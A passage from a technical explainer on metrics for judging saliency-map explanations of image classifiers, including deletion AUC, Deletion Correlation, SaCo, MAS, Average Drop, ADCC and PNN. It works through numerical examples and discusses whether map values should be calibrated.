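On 5,000 small photographs and the normally trained network, Grad-CAM was the only one of six methods to do worse than random on deletion and the only one to do better than random on insertion. Nielsen and colleagues took Grad-CAM from the network's first layer instead of the last, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary Grad-CAM maps. The random baseline is still useful, because a ranking alone would not show that the other five methods did no better than random on insertion.

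The baseline has to delete pixels in a pattern comparable to the saliency map's. Random noise removes isolated specks, while a smooth map removes whole areas, and a network may react very differently to each. A better control for a smooth map would be its own mask, moved to a random place in the image.

A baseline of random masks could replace CDROP's assumed size penalty with a measured one. In the cello photograph, deleting the δ-salient pixels lowered the contrastive score by 0.79 for the ordinary map and by 0.51 for the much smaller two-stage map. If random masks of the same sizes lowered it by 0.60 and 0.10, the maps' own contributions would be 0.19 and 0.41. The subtraction would remove only the part of each drop that a random mask of the same size would also cause. For a map with one stray bright pixel, though, the map and the random mask would each delete a single pixel, so the difference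 would be close to zero however well the map ranked the other pixels.

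## Metrics that test the values as well as the order

Deletion AUC uses only the order of the pixels, so a dense map and a sparse one with the same ranking get nearly the same score. CAUC and CDROP use the values to decide how many pixels to delete, but neither tests whether a pixel valued at 0.8 matters twice as much as one valued at 0.4. Several other metrics test this by comparing the values with the effect of deleting the pixels. Most need no cut-off, though dense and sparse maps can still affect them differently.

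### Correlating values with effects

Gomez and colleagues call a map perfectly calibrated if, for any two patches, the ratio of their values equals the ratio of their effects on the class score. They test this more loosely with Deletion Correlation (DC). They delete the map's patches one at a time, highest value first, and record the fall in the score at each step. DC is the linear correlation between these falls and the values of the deleted patches. It is 1 if the falls increase linearly with the values and 0 if the two have no linear relation. Insertion Correlation (IC) starts from a blurred image, restores the patches in the same order, and correlates their values with the rises in the score.

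In the four-patch image, the values were 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and deleting the patches in that order lowered the probability by 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The DC is 0.99, but the map is not perfectly calibrated, because patch A has 1.8 times the value of patch B and 2.5 times the effect.

Adding 1 to every value makes the calibration worse, since A now has only 1.27 times the value of B, but DC stays at 0.99. A correlation doesn't change when all the values shift by a constant or grow by the same factor, so DC cannot detect a raised background. It also cannot detect nearly equal values, since squeezing the four values into the range 0.5001 to 0.5009, with the same relative spacing, gives 0.99 again. If all the values are exactly equal, the formula divides by zero, giving no score.

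If a map is peaked, with one patch at 1 and 195 others close to 0.1, the bright patch dominates the correlation. DC is then near zero unless deleting that patch has an unusually large effect. A score near zero is sensible if the patch is a stray bright spot in the sky. In a map of mostly zeros, the correlation mainly compares the average effect of deleting the non-zero patches with that of deleting the zero-valued ones. The individual effects of the zero-valued patches still depend on the arbitrary order in which they are deleted.

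Gomez and colleagues measured 11 kinds of map on photographs of birds. DC ranged from 0.10 for ProtoPNet to 0.57 for RISE, and IC from −0.12 for Grad-CAM to 0.04 for ProtoTree. They concluded that the values predict the effects of insertion about as well as random numbers would. Testing the values also changed the ranking of the methods. Among the six kinds of map for ResNet50, RISE had the best DC but the fourth-best deletion AUC.

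The gap between DC and IC may come largely from the procedure. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) deleted pixels from a photograph of a linnet, a tenth at a time, in the order given by each of three maps, one of them random. With every map, the probability had fallen by more than 0.9 once 30% of the pixels were gone. Early deletions therefore have large effects whatever the map highlights, and they also remove the pixels with the highest values in the map.

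Suppose a random map has ten evenly spaced values, and deletion lowers the score by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in the first three steps, then has no further effect. The map's DC is 0.75, higher than any in Gomez and colleagues' table, which doesn't include a random map. If insertion were the exact reverse, with all the rises in the last three steps, the IC would be −0.75. Blurring makes the real difference between DC and IC smaller, but a DC of 0.57 is weak evidence of calibration without a random baseline.

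An older test avoids this problem by deleting random sets of pixels. Ancona and colleagues introduced the property it measures, Sensitivity-n, in 2018. It is closely related to calibration, which Gomez and colleagues later believed they were the first to measure. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes how to test Sensitivity-n. The experimenter blackens *N* random pixels, records the probability and the total saliency of those pixels, and repeats this 100 times. The result for that *N* is the correlation between the probabilities and the saliency totals. The experimenter then repeats the procedure for other values of *N*.

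Sparse maps cause a different problem for Sensitivity-n. If 5% of the pixels are non-zero and *N* is 10, about 60% of the random sets contain only zeros, so the map predicts the same effect for all of them. A constant background, however, adds the same amount to every total, so it leaves the correlation unchanged.

Replacing the linear correlation with a rank correlation would stop a single bright patch from dominating. But the metric would again test only the order of the map's values, so squaring them would not change the score.

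### Comparing equal groups

Wu and colleagues designed the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo) to compare the effects of bright and dark pixels directly. SaCo deletes one group of pixels at a time, starting from the intact image each time. In ordinary deletion, the classifier never sees an image that lacks only the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels, because the other nine-tenths have already been deleted.

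They sort the pixels by value and divide them into $K$ groups of equal size, usually ten. For each group $G_i$ they add up the values to get $s_i$, fill the group with the image's mean colour, and record the fall in probability, $\Delta_i$. They then go through every pair of groups. If the group with the higher total also has at least as large an effect, the pair counts in the map's favour, and otherwise it counts against it. The weight of each pair is the difference between the two totals:

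$$\text{SaCo} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} |s_i - s_j|}, \qquad \sigma_{ij} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \Delta_i \ge \Delta_j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The result runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. A random map should score about zero on average, since each pair is equally likely to be in the right or wrong order.

In the four-patch image, each patch is a group. Deleting A alone lowers the probability by 0.5, and deleting D alone lowers it by 0.1. Suppose deleting B alone lowers it by 0.15 and deleting C alone lowers it by 0.2. The six pairwise differences in saliency value add up to 2.6. Only B and C are in the wrong order, and their saliency values differ by 0.2. SaCo is therefore (2.4 − 0.2)/2.6, or 0.85.

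Like DC, SaCo doesn't change when someone adds a constant to the map or multiplies it by a positive number. Wu and colleagues intended this. They considered weighting each pair by the ratio of the totals, but rescaling a map to the range 0 to 1 can make such ratios enormous. Because of this invariance, SaCo cannot test the ratios in Gomez and colleagues' definition of calibration. An almost flat map can score as well as a map with strong contrast, and an exactly flat map has no score.

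Because SaCo groups pixels, a single stray pixel doesn't ruin it as it does a relative threshold. In the earlier example of a round spot, the values add up to about 2,500, so a pixel with the value 3 hardly changes the total of the top group. A whole bright patch has more influence. If two of 196 patches have the value 1 and the rest 0.1, only comparisons with the top group have any weight, and the map scores badly if that group's effect is smaller than those of most other groups.

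SaCo tests little when a map is mostly zeros. If 5% of the pixels are non-zero and there are ten groups, the first group holds all the non-zero pixels and the other nine each sum to zero. Only the nine comparisons with the first group count, and they all have equal weight. The score then depends on how many of the nine groups have a larger effect than the first, and the values of the non-zero pixels don't affect it.

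SaCo also tests the effects less thoroughly than the saliency values, because it uses only the order of the effects. It gives a pair its full weight whether one effect exceeds the other by 0.5 or by 0.001, even though Wu and colleagues state that two groups with a larger difference in saliency should have a larger difference in influence. If deleting A lowered the probability by 0.21 instead of 0.5, the four-patch map would still score 0.85.

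Wu and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on three vision transformers. The table gives the average SaCo on ImageNet for seven of them. (ATTCAT combines token features, their gradients and attention weights.)

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic Attention Explainability | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| ATTCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
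| Attention rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| LRP | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

Attention rollout scored about twice as high as Grad-CAM, even though its raw maps are fairly flat and have no zeros, so density is not a great disadvantage on this metric. The number of groups matters more. ATTCAT scores far below Generic Attention Explainability with five groups but almost matches it with 20.

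The strongest evidence for SaCo is that random maps scored close to zero on it in all three data sets. On the usual deletion metrics, random maps sometimes beat established methods, including Transformer Attribution. SaCo's ranking of images also had a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.22 with those of the four older metrics in the study, which had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another. This shows that SaCo measures something different from the older metrics, but it doesn't show that SaCo measures calibration well.

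### Matching shares of the total

Walker and colleagues introduced Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) in 2024. Unlike DC and SaCo, MAS detects a raised background, because it uses each pixel's share of the map's total value. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which applies MAS to models that combine images and text, explains that this share should match the change in the model's response.

During deletion, the program tracks two curves. One is the classifier's response, rescaled to run from 1 for the intact image to 0 at the end point. The other is the share of the map's total value that remains:

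$$m_k = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of the values deleted by step } k}{\text{sum of all the values}}.$$

If the first few pixels hold 60% of the total attribution, deleting them should remove about 60% of the response. MAS adds the gap between the attribution and response curves to the deletion curve before taking the area, so a mismatch worsens the score. Lower scores are better for deletion and higher scores are better for insertion. Martino and Tschiatschek use a blurred image as the end point and leave out photographs for which blurring doesn't lower the classifier's confidence. They also prevent the deletion curve from rising and the insertion curve from falling.

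The table compares the three approaches on the four-patch image. Its last column gives the average gap between the two curves, not the full MAS.

| Map | Deletion AUC | DC | SaCo | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| 1 added to every value | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Softmax, coefficient 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| Softmax, coefficient 10 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
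| All but the highest set to zero | 0.30 to 0.375 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.13 to 0.22 |

A different map scores best on each metric. DC is highest for the flatter softmax map, SaCo is highest for the clipped map with three zeros, and the gap is smallest for the original. The clipped map gets a perfect SaCo score because B and C, the pair that was in the wrong order, are now tied, and a tied pair has no weight. Adding the constant changes only the gap.

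The background of a dense map can hold most of the map's total because its small values add up over many pixels. Suppose the classifier's response falls linearly to zero over the first 30% of the deletions, whichever map supplies the order. The average gap is then 0.35 for a flat map, 0.31 for the map with two patches at 1 and the other 194 at 0.1, and about 0.13 for a map with equal values in 5% of the image and zeros elsewhere. The peaked dense map scores nearly as badly as the flat one because 91% of its total lies outside the two bright patches.

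This result is fair if the background values mean that the background matters. They don't mean that in an unscaled RISE map, and subtracting the lowest value before the test could greatly improve the score. MAS therefore depends on how the map is scaled, a dependence that DC and SaCo were designed to avoid. It also gives better scores to maps whose remaining total falls as fast as the prediction does, and how fast the prediction falls depends partly on the fill.

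### When a nearly white map wins

Values can also enter a test directly, as brightness, as they do in Average Drop. If $y$ is the class probability for the original image and $o$ the probability after multiplying the image by the map, then

$$\text{Average Drop} = 100 \times \frac{\max(0,\; y-o)}{y},$$

averaged over the images. Lower is better, since a good map should keep whatever the classifier needs.

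A dense map's high background leaves more of the image visible and so usually improves its score, which is the opposite of what Elisha and colleagues feared from a threshold. A map with one extreme pixel scores badly because scaling by the maximum darkens everything else. A sparse map blacks out most of the image, so it scores well only if the remaining part is enough for the classifier.

Fake-CAM, from *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, is an extreme case of the first of these effects. Its map is all ones except for a single zero in the top-left corner. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Average Increase is the percentage of images that score higher when masked, and higher is better.

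| Map | Average Drop | Average Increase | Deletion AUC (×100) | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.38 | 47.54 | 38.06 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 24.27 | 17.49 | 75.27 |
| Score-CAM | 8.61 | 46.00 | 13.33 | 78.14 |

Fake-CAM beats both real methods on Average Drop and Average Increase, which use the map's values, but it is by far the worst on deletion AUC, which uses only their order. All of its pixels have the same value except one in a corner, which comes last, so the order of the rest depends on the sorting routine.

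ADCC, the combined score proposed as a correction, is a harmonic mean:

$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{Average Drop}}}.$$

All the terms run from 0 to 1. Coherency measures how similar the map is to a new map made from the darkened image, and complexity is in effect the map's average value. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so the 1 − complexity term is almost zero. A harmonic mean is close to zero if any of its terms is, so the whole score is almost zero too.

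The map that Domeniconi and colleagues used to get a misleadingly high ADCC is 0.5 almost everywhere, so its complexity is 0.5. If its coherency is 1 and halving the image's brightness lowers the confidence by 10%, its ADCC is 73 on the table's scale, close to Grad-CAM's 75.

Domeniconi and colleagues' metric, ARCC, uses the values only in its complexity and coherency terms. In one example, they flattened a Grad-CAM++ map by raising every value to the power of one eighth, which turns 0.01 into 0.56. The order-based part stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. ARCC thus responds to flattening, but the drop doesn't show that the new values misrepresent how the classifier used the picture, because the complexity term would lower a broad map's score even if the classifier used the whole picture.

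### Checking each band of values

The cut-off at half the maximum has also returned in a newer metric that checks more of the map. *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, introduces an explanation method that looks for evidence both for and against a class. To test such maps, it proposes a metric called PNN, which divides a map's values from 0 to 1 into three bands:

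- Values of at least 0.5 should mark evidence for the class, and masking them should lower the confidence.
- Values from 0.1 up to 0.5 should mark evidence against the class, and masking them should raise it.
- Values below 0.1 should mark irrelevant pixels, and masking them should change little.

Unlike CAUC and CDROP, PNN also tests the pixels below the cut-off. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, masking the middle band gave a negative result for all 14 methods, from −0.22 to −0.76. Confidence in the class fell instead of rising, so the pixels in that band had not, on the whole, been lowering it.

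Smooth maps would be expected to fail in this way. In the round-spot example, the top band contains 1,742 pixels, and about 4,000 pixels in the middle band form a ring around them. That ring will often cover the rest of the object. If the background of a dense map is at 0.3, the middle band also contains nearly the whole background. A sparse map with no values between 0.1 and 0.5 has an empty middle band, so masking that band changes nothing and gives a result of zero, which would be better than the results of all 14 methods.

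In the experiments, the score hardly depends on the lower cut-off but does depend on the upper one. *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* uses 0.5 as the default and recommends a range from 0.3 to 0.5. It also acknowledges that the metric mainly suits methods whose values fall into these three bands, and that its own method sometimes gives similar values to evidence for and against the class. PNN is therefore a useful check for someone who reads the bands in this way. Using it to rank methods in general assumes a meaning that most of their designers never gave the values.

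### Should the values be calibrated?

The designers of many saliency methods promised to show where the important pixels are, not how much each one matters, so they could make the same complaint about DC, SaCo and MAS. Gomez and colleagues accept this point and write that, because nobody had studied calibration before, low correlations do not make a method unsatisfactory.

Shanklin and colleagues give the complaint a more general basis. A list of importance values doesn't determine whether people should read it as a prediction of how the output changes when features change, as a ranking, or as a way to select a few features. Only two of the eight faithfulness criteria they analyse compare the values with changes in the output. The other six use the values at most to choose or rank features. They also prove that each of three common criteria can rank two explanations in the opposite order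 from the others, so there may be no neutral choice.

Infidelity, one of the two criteria that use the values, is far stricter than a correlation. It multiplies each value by the change in its feature and adds up the products to predict the change in output. The score is the average squared error of these predictions. Adding a constant to every value, or doubling them all, generally changes the score, so a map scaled to run from 0 to 1 for display could do badly even if its proportions were perfect. This makes infidelity a reasonable test of a method whose values are meant to be in the units of the output, but a poor test of a heatmap.

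Wu and colleagues reply that explanation methods assume that higher values mean greater influence and that larger differences in value mean larger differences in influence. The way people read heatmaps supports this reply, since they take a much brighter spot to be much more important. A designer who wants to show only the pixels' order of influence could colour them by rank. The maps with and without a raised background would then look the same, as they should if only the order matters.

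The complaint is also inconsistent with ranking methods by CAUC or CDROP, because $n_\delta$ is meaningless if only the order of the values matters.

A pixel may not have one correct value. In the four-patch image, deleting A, B, C and D in turn accounts for 62.5%, 25%, 12.5% and 0% of the total fall. Restoring them in the same order, starting from a fully deleted image, accounts for 37.5%, 37.5%, 12.5% and 12.5% of the rise. The restoration figures come from the reverse deletion order in the first example. No map can match both sets of shares, so none can have a perfect MAS for both deletion and insertion.

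Shanklin and colleagues describe the same difficulty in a model that assesses loan applications. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method, which averages a factor's effect over all possible orders, gives credit history and credit use 2 each and so ranks them last. But correcting either one alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either other factor. SaCo deletes each group by itself, so it would give a higher score to a ranking that puts these two first.

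Deleting one thing at a time can also miss important evidence. If a network can recognise "sheep" from either of two sheep in an image, deleting one may hardly lower the probability, even though the network depends on at least one being there. A low SaCo can then mean that the map and the test divide credit between the sheep differently, rather than that the map's values are arbitrary.

Asking for calibrated values is therefore reasonable only if we also state which deletions they should predict. Gomez and colleagues left the question of whether viewers would benefit to future user studies. They note that in most studies, showing people a saliency map did little to improve their understanding of the model, so any benefit from better-calibrated values could be hard to detect.
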